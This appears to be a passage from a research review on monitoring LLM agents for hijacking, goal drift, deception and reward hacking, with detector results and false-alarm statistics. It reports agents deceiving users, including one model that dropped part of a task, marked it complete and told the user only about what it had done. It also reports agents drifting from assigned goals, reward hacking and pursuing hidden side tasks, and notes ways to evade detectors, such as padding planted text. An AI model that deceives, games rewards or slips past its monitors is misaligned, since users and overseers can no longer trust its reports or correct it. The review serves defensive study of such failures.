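These detectors analyze actions and text. TrajAD also analyzes stated reasoning, but none of them measures how that reasoning changes between steps. They are useful baselines for an explanation-based monitor, which would have to catch cases they miss on the same runs.

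### Rare attacks, new tools and new benchmarks

The mix of successful and failed runs in a test set can make a poor monitor look strong. One of the live monitors that Cho and colleagues tested on SWE-agent achieved an F1 of 0.904, but flagging every run would have scored 0.914 because 84.3% of the runs were failures. Judging from the reported figures, the monitor also flagged about 84% of the successful runs.

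*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of trajectory detectors, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and about half in the tests of these three detectors. No evaluation varied that share, and six had no test on a second benchmark or source. In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues published tests of these conditions using their own simple detectors, a reconstruction of a published design and one released monitor. Their results are a reason for caution about how researchers test such systems, but they don't directly measure the three detectors.

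One detector counts which tools an agent calls and adds general features such as run length. It had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift, a synthetic collection of hijacked runs, but if only 2% of runs were attacks, just 7.6% of its alarms would be correct. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of the harmless runs included as hard cases, so a test set without hard cases would make it look much better.

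Unfamiliar tools changed which detector performed best. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, a sequence model's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, below the 0.830 of a simple detector that never used tool names. The simple detector overtook the sequence model when about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools. At the sequence model's original threshold, its false-alarm rate per trajectory rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The model had never encountered an unknown tool in training. Randomly hiding some tool names during training prevented most of this decline in performance and kept the false-alarm rate at 7% or less.

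Resetting the threshold is less effective, because it can return the number of alarms to normal without making them more accurate. When Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled runs from an unfamiliar domain to restore the original alarm rate, the sequence model's detection rate fell sharply, to between 12% and 27%.

The detectors did even worse on a benchmark they weren't trained on. Those trained on AgentDrift had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, while the same designs trained on AgentDojo reached 0.74 to 0.996. Much of the apparent skill came from traces of how the researchers had built each benchmark. In AgentDrift's training data, "2026" appeared in 74% of benign runs but only 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, searching for five fixed attack phrases alone gave an AUROC of 0.998. Attackers can exploit such cues. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text reduced one detector's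 detection rate from 77% to 3%, because the detector had learned to associate long tool outputs with harmless runs. Abbasi and colleagues didn't test whether the padded attacks would still work.

The released monitor, AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It needs no training on either benchmark. A language model reads the user's request and the agent's actions, and judges whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the level score had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. This result may be optimistic, because Meta had evaluated the same prompt on AgentDojo. Even with this AUROC, fewer than one in ten of the monitor's alarms would be correct at a 2% attack rate.

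## When a goal change or deception produces a sudden shift

No alarm rule can find a change that leaves the explanations as they were. The case for expecting a jump when an agent changes its goal or begins to deceive rests on three premises:

1. A change of goal changes the reasons for the agent's actions, and does so within a step or two.
2. The method of explanation tracks those reasons.
3. Explanations change less than this during ordinary work.

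The hypothesis needs all three premises to hold, so a monitor can miss most harmful changes even if each premise holds more often than not. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of harmful changes are sudden, the explanations reflect 70% of the sudden ones, and 80% of those stand out from ordinary variation. The detection rate is then $0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \approx 34\%$.

| Case | What happens to the agent's reasons | Expected shift between steps |
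|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | A new instruction begins to drive its actions | A jump when the agent reads or first obeys it |
| Chance discovery, such as an answer file | A shortcut becomes available | A jump at the discovery or at first use |
| Gradual drift | Influence moves a little at each step | Small at every step, perhaps never enough for an alarm |
| Deception from the first step | Nothing changes | None, because the baseline is already deceptive |
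| New phase of work | The subtask changes but the goal doesn't | A harmless jump |
| Tool error | The agent deals with an obstacle | A harmless jump, often followed by a return |
| User's correction | The goal changes, as it should | A harmless jump at the user's message |

### A known trigger and a later lie

A planted instruction is the most favourable case for the hypothesis, because something new enters the context at a definite step. In *Get my drift?*, the activations began to move where the planted instruction started. A chance discovery can have a similar effect. In Anthropic's leaked-answer episode, features for cheating became active once the answer appeared.

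The deception may come much later than the shift. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressure, such as a notice from an authority or a corrupted file. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add and remove songs in Spotify. After a notice that threatened its future eligibility, it gave up on the removals, marked the task as complete and told the user only about the additions. A shift score might jump when the notice arrives, well before the misleading report. That would be a useful early warning, but an agent that gave up on the removals and admitted it would probably produce the same jump.

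The timing of the pressure also matters. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user when an authority notice arrived before its first step, and reran them with the notice delivered later. With the notice at step 2, the model deceived in 12 of 23 judged runs. Some of that drop would probably have occurred on any rerun, because they had selected only tasks on which the model deceived. With the notice scheduled for step 15, only 9 of the 24 runs received it, and four of the six deceptive runs showed no sign that it had arrived. A known trigger is therefore a good place to look for a shift, but its presence doesn't prove it caused the deception.

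### Goal drift in a trading simulation

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies goal changes in an agent that manages investments for a fictional firm. The system prompt sets the goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Pressure to change the goal comes from news about more successful competitors and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders, but never from a direct instruction. Once the agent drifts, it also receives articles that praise its new strategy. In this setting, each run lasts 30 steps of one trading quarter each.

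The drift score compares the agent with a baseline run without pressure:

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

Here $\phi_e$ is the share of the available budget that the agent under pressure has invested in line with its goal so far, and $\phi_b$ is the same share in the baseline run. If the shares are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.2. With a prompt that only stated the goal, the four models' final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to ignore every other objective, nearly eliminated the drift.

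These scores can't show whether the drift was sudden, because they accumulate over the run. For example, an agent with the same budget every quarter might follow its goal perfectly for ten quarters and then put all new money into the wrong stocks. If it never sells anything and the baseline agent makes no mistakes, its score is 0.09 after quarter 11, 0.33 after quarter 15 and 0.67 after quarter 30. The curve climbs slowly even though the agent's behavior changed in a single step. Averaging over 20 runs, as Arike and colleagues did, smooths the curve further.

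Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer models in the same simulation with a score that describes the portfolio at each step:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}.$$

$B_{\text{goal}}$ is the amount in stocks that fit the goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ the amount in stocks that don't, and $B_{\text{total}}$ the total budget. The score jumps from 0 to 1 if the agent moves all its money at once, and it can return to 0 if the agent corrects itself. Under the original pressure, all the newer models stayed at essentially zero drift for 30 steps, so there was no shift whose timing could be measured.

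They were less robust when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse from the moment they took over, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Such a run may have no jump at the takeover, because the new agent continues a pattern already in its context. A baseline built from earlier steps would include that pattern as normal behavior.

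The clearest sudden changes came from an experiment in which Menon and colleagues changed an agent's goal partway through. The agent pursued profit for 15 steps before they edited its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Over the next ten steps, the models almost always followed one goal or the other completely. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A monitor that looks for sudden shifts would probably have flagged the agents that obeyed the new instruction but not those that ignored it.

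Defenders of the approach could reply that the monitor should have a record of when the instructions change, so it could raise an alarm if no shift occurred at that step. This would also help when agents fail to sell the stocks they bought for a temporary goal after that goal has ended, which Arike and colleagues found happened often, and more often than wrong purchases. Neither experiment tested such an alarm.

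### Sudden in one run, gradual on average

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in programming in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave an agent 12 requests in random order and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. One rule was to save time by using a cached login instead of rechecking the user's credentials before sensitive operations. Pressure came from comments in the code, which ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to warnings about regulators.

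Under pressure to put security first, GPT-5 mini broke the efficiency rule increasingly often, and by the ninth request it did so in all ten runs. The score for each request is either 0 or 1, so a single run can only jump, even though the average across runs rose gradually. If each run had switched permanently at a different request, the average would still have climbed steadily. The published averages don't show when each run switched or whether it switched back.

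The direction of this drift also makes an alarm harder to interpret. GPT-5 mini was disobeying its instructions in order to make the program safer. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for efficiency, it showed little drift. An operator would want to know about disobedience in either direction, but might respond very differently.

The trading and programming experiments recorded only the agents' behaviour, not attributions, activations or features at each step, so even a sudden change in behaviour doesn't show that the explanations would have changed as suddenly.

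### Drift without a new reason

Some drift happens because an agent loses track of its original reason for acting. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In binding drift, the goal is still in the context, but the model loses the connection between the goal and the object it concerns. In commitment drift, the original intention is missing from later contexts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) identifies context compression, which lets an agent keep working when its context is full, as a possible cause of silent changes. If the summary of the old context omits the user's instruction, the agent can stop following it without receiving a new one. Because compression happens at a known step, a monitor could compare explanations just before and after it.

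Arike and colleagues suggest a more gradual cause of drift, in which agents copy the patterns in their own history. They replaced the agent's messages and tool results from the temporary-goal phase with meaningless sentences, and drift scores rose as the number of these examples increased. When they instead used a single, equally long block of repeated text, the scores were mostly much lower, so distance from the system prompt alone doesn't explain the drift. They call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The results also warrant caution because an agent that imitates meaningless sentences can't call its trading tools and receives the maximum drift score, whether or not its goal has changed.

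If agents drift by imitation, the first premise still holds, but in a weaker form. Their past actions influence the next action more and the system prompt influences it less, which an accurate attribution should reflect. But the influence of past actions may grow only slightly at each step. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as emerging from actions that each look plausible, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that gradual drift produces no detectable anomaly at any single step.

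A simulation in *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) shows how a monitor can miss slow drift. Three kinds of drift ran for 1,000 steps each, and none triggered the enforcement rules. In two of the three, an ordinary anomaly detector's score rose and then fell because drifted behaviour had become part of its reference. A measure with a frozen reference kept rising in all three, though it took between 336 and 802 steps to reach 0.20. The best reply to the objection about slow drift is therefore to compare each step with a fixed record from the start instead of looking for a sudden jump.

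### Whether stated goals follow behaviour

Arike and colleagues' interviews give some support to the second premise, that explanations track the agent's reasons. At the end of each run, they asked the agent what goal it was pursuing, and another model classified the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least, never named a misaligned goal, while GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, did so in a large majority of runs. Because this result compares different models and the interviews took place only at the end of runs, it doesn't show that an agent's account changes at the same step as its behaviour.

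Menon and colleagues found that, with a less explicit system prompt, agents often wrote messages that fitted the assigned goal while their portfolios still drifted from it. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity in the prompt, which didn't make clear that the agent should also reinvest the money in its existing stocks. If so, the agent stated its goal sincerely but misunderstood what it required, and there was no goal change for its explanations to reflect.

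### Deception probes

Deception that begins at step 1 leaves no honest step for comparison, so a monitor needs a level score, which deception probes provide. The best-known example comes from a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends. The model reads the same factual statements under two instructions: to pretend to be an honest person, and to pretend to be a deceptive one. A linear classifier learns to identify the instruction from the model's activations. Because the statements are the same under both instructions, the classifier has to rely on the effect of the instruction rather than on the facts.

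The original probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading, but it sometimes flagged completely honest responses as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to a different model, Gemma 2 9B, and got an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. On one set, in which the model is pressured to misstate a fact it can otherwise state correctly, the AUROC was 0.374, so honest responses tended to score higher than deceptive ones.

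The wording of the two training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes. Choosing the best wording for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues chose it after seeing the results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar limit in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred well between several kinds of true and false statement but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A low score may therefore mean only that the agent is deceiving in a way the probe never learned to detect.

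Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, respond with more data and larger probes. They trained on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained statements that the model had reason to believe were false. To monitor an agent, they append a question after every tool call, such as whether it did anything the user did not ask for. They then supply the answer themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes", and subtract the probe's scores:

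$$s_t = f(H_t, \text{No}) - f(H_t, \text{Yes}),$$

where $H_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $f$ is the probe's estimate that the answer is a lie. If the estimates are 0.9 for "No" and 0.2 for "Yes", the score is 0.7.

The agents worked on ordinary tasks, and some also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one test environment and 0.980 in another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions. These scores measure how well each method classifies individual steps, not how well it detects a change within a run, because each step counts separately and the harmless steps come from both honest runs and the period before the side task began.

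Hollinsworth and colleagues show one run in which the score crosses its threshold at the step where the side task begins. The agent had the hidden instruction from the start and first acted on it at that step, so its goal did not change there, even though the jump looks like the one the hypothesis predicts. Deception planned from step 1 can therefore still produce a sudden shift later, if the monitor's question is about what the agent has done. Because "No" remains a lie from then on, the score should stay high, and comparing neighbouring steps would find only the first jump. These runs would be a good test for shift scores because the start of each side task is labelled.

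Hidden goals from training are harder to detect because no instruction in the context reveals them. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight versions of one model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial could be a lie from one version and the truth from another, so the text alone was not enough to identify the lies. The probes separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.997 for five of the eight versions.

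One of these versions steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its lies to business customers at a 2% false-alarm rate per response. When the model denied the same goal to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of its answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is in the role it takes with free users. A level score may depend on which role the agent is playing, so a change of role could look like a change in honesty.

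Choosing a threshold can also be difficult even when the AUROC is high. Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models, but it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive trajectories at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral steps. It caught 21 when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral steps, and all 37 at 5%. They computed the activations by feeding the transcripts to another model, so probes on the agents' own activations might do better or worse. A model trained against a monitor can also learn to keep the monitor's score low.

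Most studies of strategic deception use explicit prompts or strong guidance to produce it, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). The signals of instructed deception may differ from those of an agent that begins to deceive for its own reasons.

### A tendency without an opportunity

An accurate signal of bad intent may still not show when a bad action happens. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data, on examples of reward hacking, or on mixtures of the two. They then ran the models in a text-based household simulation with added opportunities to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader. At each step, they recorded a reward-hacking score from 0 to 1, using the classifier design from *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal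 Activations*. The table gives the results for the Qwen model.

| Training data | Average signal | Rate of cheating actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| Mix05 | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| Mix10 | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| Mix50 | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Reward hacking only | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The version with the strongest signal rarely cheated, and Mix10 cheated more often than the harmless version despite having a weaker signal. The cheating rates may be about double the true rates, because the data contain 184 cheating actions in 7,322 steps, half as many as the rates imply. The same action was probably counted under two labels. Halving every rate would not change how the versions compare.

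Wilhelm and Kao interpret the signal as a latent tendency that becomes action only in some circumstances. They also tried to predict the next action from information available one step earlier. For undesirable actions in general, the signal alone had an AUROC of 0.565, and adding the model's uncertainty about its next words and facts about the situation raised this to 0.667. For cheating, the signal alone had an AUROC of 0.769, and adding the other information lowered it slightly. About three quarters of the cheating came from Mix50, so the higher AUROC for cheating may partly reflect differences between the versions rather than accurate prediction of when cheating occurs within a run.

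The study's second environment, a simulated online shop, had no option to cheat a grader, so risk there meant a poor purchase. A predictor for Qwen that used the signal and the model's uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.596 for poor purchases, and the data contained only 30 of them. This is weak evidence that the method carries over.

Wilhelm and Kao compared the signal early and late in the reasoning before an action and found no general rise before risky actions, which is discouraging for a shift score. The pattern varied between versions of the model. They made this comparison within steps, so the signal could still rise from one step to the next.

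Subtracting the corresponding direction from the activations reduced cheating in some of the mixed versions, so the signal is relevant to behaviour. Someone monitoring an agent could therefore treat it as a warning that the agent is prone to cheat, and watch more closely when an opportunity appears. In the coding run, the agent may have been ready to cheat from step 1 and found its first chance at step 24. In that case, attributions would change when the answer file appeared, while a feature for the tendency would stay level throughout.

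### Shifts in ordinary work

The third premise is the weakest for agents that do varied work. A new phase, a failed tool call or a correction from the user changes what the agent has to do next, so its explanations must also change to stay accurate. Such changes were common in the coding runs that Bouzenia and Pradel examined. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls distinguishing acceptable adaptation from goal drift an open challenge. An agent that adapts by reordering its priorities after new intelligence may change plan as abruptly as one that drifts by optimising for a wrong reading of its orders.

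It is best to judge a shift by its context as well as its size. A monitor could allow for a large shift after a user's correction, or compare the shift after a tool error with those in earlier recoveries from similar errors. This works well when the event comes from a trusted source, such as the user. It is riskier for tool outputs, because they can contain planted instructions, and a monitor that ignores every shift after a tool output would also ignore shifts caused by an attack. After tool outputs, the monitor has to check the content of the new explanation, for instance whether the action still follows from the user's request.

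### Diagnosing a flagged step

After an alarm, resampling is a good way to start finding out what changed. The investigator restores the history up to the flagged step and has the model generate that step again, perhaps 20 times, without carrying out the actions. If an agent sent a customer list to a stranger and does so again in 16 of 20 attempts, its situation strongly favours that action. If it does so in only one, the original action was unlikely and may be weak evidence about its goal.

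The investigator can then remove a suspected input and repeat the test. Suppose the agent had just read a web page, and it sends the list in 1 of 20 attempts when that page is removed. The rate falls from 80% to 5%, a difference of 75 percentage points with a standard error of about 10, so the page clearly mattered. A fall from 6 of 20 to 3 of 20 would be inconclusive, because the difference is 15 points and the standard error is about 13.

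Deleting the instruction can mislead if the agent copied it into its notes, because the copy may be enough to produce the action. The investigator should remove any copies too. The trading agents' reaction to meaningless text suggests that substituting a harmless page is better than leaving a gap or inserting nonsense. *AgentDecept* applies this principle to whole tasks by pairing each one with a version that has the same objective but no pressure. Rerunning from the flagged step gives a cleaner comparison, because two complete runs may diverge for unrelated reasons long before that step.

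If no single removal changes the action, the cause may be spread over many earlier steps or lie in the model's training. Giving the same history to a different model can help separate these two explanations. Arike and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued histories written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own, although most of the individual differences were not statistically significant. The two models still differed greatly when given the same history, which suggests that drift depends on the model as well as the context.

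The last thing to compare is the agent's stated reason. Saebo and colleagues used a judge to look for violations that the agent had openly planned. In some runs without pressure, agents increasingly broke a rule against writing passwords directly into the code, but the judge found no matching plans, which suggests mistakes rather than a change of goal. The judge was less consistent than a simple search of the code, so the absence of matching plans is only moderate evidence that the violations were unplanned. If an agent gives a reason other than the web page for sending the customer list, but stops sending it once the page is gone, its stated reason was at best incomplete.

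## False alarms and what they cost

Regenerating a flagged step 20 times is practical for ten alarms a day but not for ten thousand. The number of alarms depends mainly on the harmless runs, because they usually far outnumber the harmful ones and each gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm.

### How false alarms add up over a run

If each harmless step has a probability $p$ of triggering an alarm, and the steps are independent, a run of $n$ steps triggers at least one alarm with probability

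$$R = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

At a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, $R$ is 22.6% after 5 steps, 40.1% after 10, 64.2% after 20 and 87.1% after 40. A monitor that is right about 95% of harmless steps would therefore interrupt about seven in eight harmless runs of 40 steps. To keep the rate at 1% per run, the designer needs

$$p = 1 - 0.99^{1/40} \approx 0.025\%,$$

or one false alarm in 4,000 steps. A run of 500 steps would need one in 50,000.

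Real steps are not independent. Gao gives limits that hold for any kind of dependence:

$$p \le R \le \min(1, np).$$

The lower limit applies if false alarms always hit the same runs, for instance when an unusual task makes every step look odd. The upper limit applies if no run has more than one false alarm. A shift score tends to produce alarms in pairs, since one odd step differs from both the step before it and the step after it. If the 40 steps formed 20 pairs that always triggered together, a 5% rate per step would affect 64% of harmless runs, compared with 87% if the steps were independent. But a designer who sets the rate at 0.025% per step doesn't need to know how alarms at different steps are related, because the upper limit, $np$, is then only 1%.

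It is simpler to set the threshold by whole runs, as a designer can with a cumulative sum. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, treat a harmless sequence as one false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold. Given $n$ harmless sequences for calibration, of which a share $\hat R$ would trigger an alarm, they choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

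$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 99 sequences and a limit of 5%, at most four may trigger an alarm. The rule keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, although an unlucky set can still produce a higher rate.

Schirmer and colleagues tested this on mathematical reasoning and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. It raised alarms earlier than more elaborate statistical tests, about halfway through an incorrect solution, but it still missed many wrong solutions when the signal was weak. With about 30% false alarms on solutions by a small Mistral model, it caught more than 90% of the wrong ones using an external checker's scores and about half using the model's own word probabilities.

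*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts false alarms the same way for agents that use tools. Its monitor reads each action and result and estimates the risk that the run will fail. With a threshold meant to flag 10% of successful runs, the monitor detected between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Some older methods detected as many failures or more on certain benchmarks, but only just before the run ended. The labels record ordinary task failure, so the results don't show how well the monitor would detect deception.

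False alarms also add up as a monitor checks more signals. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studied monitors that check whether a reply to one customer leaks another customer's data. These monitors rerun the request with the other customer's data changed and compare the two replies. Monitors that compared only the field the customer requested missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the reply, while those that compared the whole reply flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

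Xu derives a rule for when another signal is worth watching. Let $P$ be the share of leaks that the current signals would reveal, $p_j$ the share that the new signal would add, and $q_j$ the chance that the new signal changes harmlessly. If signals vary independently, adding the new one raises balanced accuracy when

$$\frac{p_j(1-q_j)}{q_j} > P.$$

Suppose a watch list of features covers 60% of harmful changes and a new feature would add 10%. If the new feature changes harmlessly in 10% of comparisons, the left side is 0.9 and the feature is worth adding. If it changes harmlessly in 20%, the left side is 0.4 and adding it would make the monitor worse.

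### When harmful runs are rare

Suppose that 10 of 100,000 runs are harmful, and that a monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, both per run. It raises 8 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. With a base rate of $\pi$, a detection rate of $D$ and a false-alarm rate of $F$, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

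Better detection would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught all ten harmful runs, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 7.4%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the rate would have to be 0.008% per run, or about one false alarm in 500,000 steps for 40-step runs.

The argument comes from computer security, where *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied it to programs that search system logs for break-ins. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two break-ins. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 records would make a third of the alarms false. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how useful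 such a program can be.

False alarms are a much smaller problem when the fault is common. Gomez found reward hacking at a rate of 23.6% on programming problems with defective tests. At that rate, 96% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A developer could therefore use the monitor to detect reward hacking on such problems, even if it is nearly useless for detecting rare sabotage.

### Gao's audit of fixed thresholds

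AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't show how many alarms a monitor will raise in use. Gao's October 2026 audit covers the same four tasks as Gao's comparison of AUROCs, including the planted instructions in AgentDojo. For each task, Gao used separate harmless cases to set thresholds for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% before looking at the test results. The table compares monitors that use only text with monitors that add activations.

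| Task | Monitor | Detection, 5% limit | Actual false alarms | Detection, 10% limit | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Text | 38% | 0.3% | 67% | 5.0% |
| High-stakes requests | Text and activations | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | Text | 61% | 4.7% | 74% | 11.8% |
| Refusals | Text and activations | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Planted instructions | Text | 5% | 2.7% | 58% | 20.0% |
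| Planted instructions | Text and activations | 3% | 0.0% | 58% | 20.0% |
| Browser failures | Both | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

Activations clearly improved detection in the first two tasks at the 5% limit. Some requests in the refusal test also appeared in the training data, but the gain on new requests was still 8 percentage points. At the 10% limit the gains were smaller, and the gain for high-stakes requests could be due to chance. No monitor in the table reached Gao's target of an 80% detection rate, although both combined monitors had AUROCs above 0.93 in these two tasks.

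The AgentDojo results depend on how Gao defined a case. The agent attempted each attacked task ten times, and Gao counted the ten attempts as one case. A case produces a false alarm if any harmless attempt crosses the threshold, and a detection if any attempt that obeyed the attacker crosses it. Cases with both kinds of attempt count toward both measures, so Gao used 75 of the 82 cases to measure false alarms and 38 to measure detection. This way of counting suits a system that retries tasks, but not one that runs each task once.

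One monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts. At the threshold for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases. Gao had required at least 40 harmful cases and therefore labels the test as having insufficient support. Still, a monitor with a true detection rate above about 9% would be unlikely to miss all 38 cases if they were independent.

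A monitor can have a high AUROC and still detect no harmful runs at a strict threshold, because AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless runs, while the threshold depends only on the highest harmless scores. Suppose 8% of harmless runs score above every harmful run and the other 92% score below them all. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that allows at most 5% false alarms is above every harmful run's score. Counting ten attempts as one case makes this worse, because the highest of several harmless scores tends to exceed a typical one.

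The looser AgentDojo threshold was meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases, but it flagged 14 of 75 (18.7%) with activations from the last token alone, and 15 of 75 (20.0%) with text or with text and activations combined. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The test tasks therefore probably differed in some way that raised the scores of harmless cases, which could also happen when a company gives its agents new work.

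An acceptable average can also hide a high false-alarm rate in one group of tasks. At the 5% limit, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack. Its false-alarm rate there was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

Gao also trained a refusal monitor to separate cases at low false-alarm rates instead of maximising AUROC. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm limit, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%. Gao had seen the test results before trying this, so it only illustrates that AUROC and usefulness can move in opposite directions.

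### How many harmless runs a threshold needs

Gao's thresholds come with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is within the limit, provided that later cases resemble the calibration cases. This requires a minimum number of harmless cases. The strictest threshold that the data can support is the highest score among $n$ harmless cases. It is too low for a 5% limit only if more than 5% of all harmless cases would score above it, which can happen only if none of the $n$ cases came from the highest-scoring 5%. For independent cases, that has a probability of $0.95^n$. Keeping it to 5% or less requires

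$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4,$$

so the designer needs at least 59 cases. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a 10% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

With the minimum of 59 harmless cases, the threshold has to be the highest harmless score, which may be so high that the monitor catches nothing. More cases allow a lower threshold. With 100 on AgentDojo, Gao could use the second-highest score for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit. The browser task had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for either limit, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor's lack of false alarms on that task shouldn't count as a success, because without a threshold it raised no alarms at all.

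Repeated attempts at one task aren't independent cases, and neither are the steps of one run. Certifying a false-alarm rate of 0.025% per step would take about 12,000 independent steps, which can't all come from one run. Scoring each run by its highest step score and certifying a rate of 1% per run takes only 299 independent runs.

When harm is rare, it is difficult even to collect a large enough sample with no harmful runs in it. Meeting the 0.008% limit from the earlier example takes about 37,400 harmless runs. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of that size contains three or four harmful runs, and if one of them has the highest score, that score becomes the threshold. Reading every run to remove the harmful ones would take more than 9,000 hours at the fifteen minutes per review in *AgentHorizon*.

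### Monitors that become less reliable on long runs

These calculations treat the monitor's accuracy as fixed, but a language model that reads the whole transcript may become less accurate as the transcript grows. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested seven Claude models from the 3.5 to 4.5 generations on simulated runs in which an agent pays a user's debts. They lengthened the runs with extra email and file searches and created harmful versions, such as a payment to an address with one letter changed or a large forbidden transfer split into smaller ones. A monitor rated each run's suspiciousness from 1 to 5. The main measure was the gap between the average ratings of harmful and harmless runs:

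$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

In contexts above 30,000 tokens, ordinary monitors could rate harmless runs as more suspicious than harmful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratings of harmless and harmful runs were nearly the same above 50,000 tokens. Monitoring can also fail on shorter transcripts. In runs below 40,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess any of the split payments, apparently treating the question as a request to help with money laundering.

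Yang and colleagues then split the task between two models. One read the full transcript and wrote a short, neutral list of relevant facts, and the other rated the run from that list alone. This raised the gap above 1.5 for most kinds of violation in the longest runs, although the weakest model gained little on complex cases. The first model's instructions were tailored to each kind of violation, an advantage the method wouldn't have against an unexpected one. The models are also no longer current. Xu's tests suggest that developers should check each model separately, since two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones.

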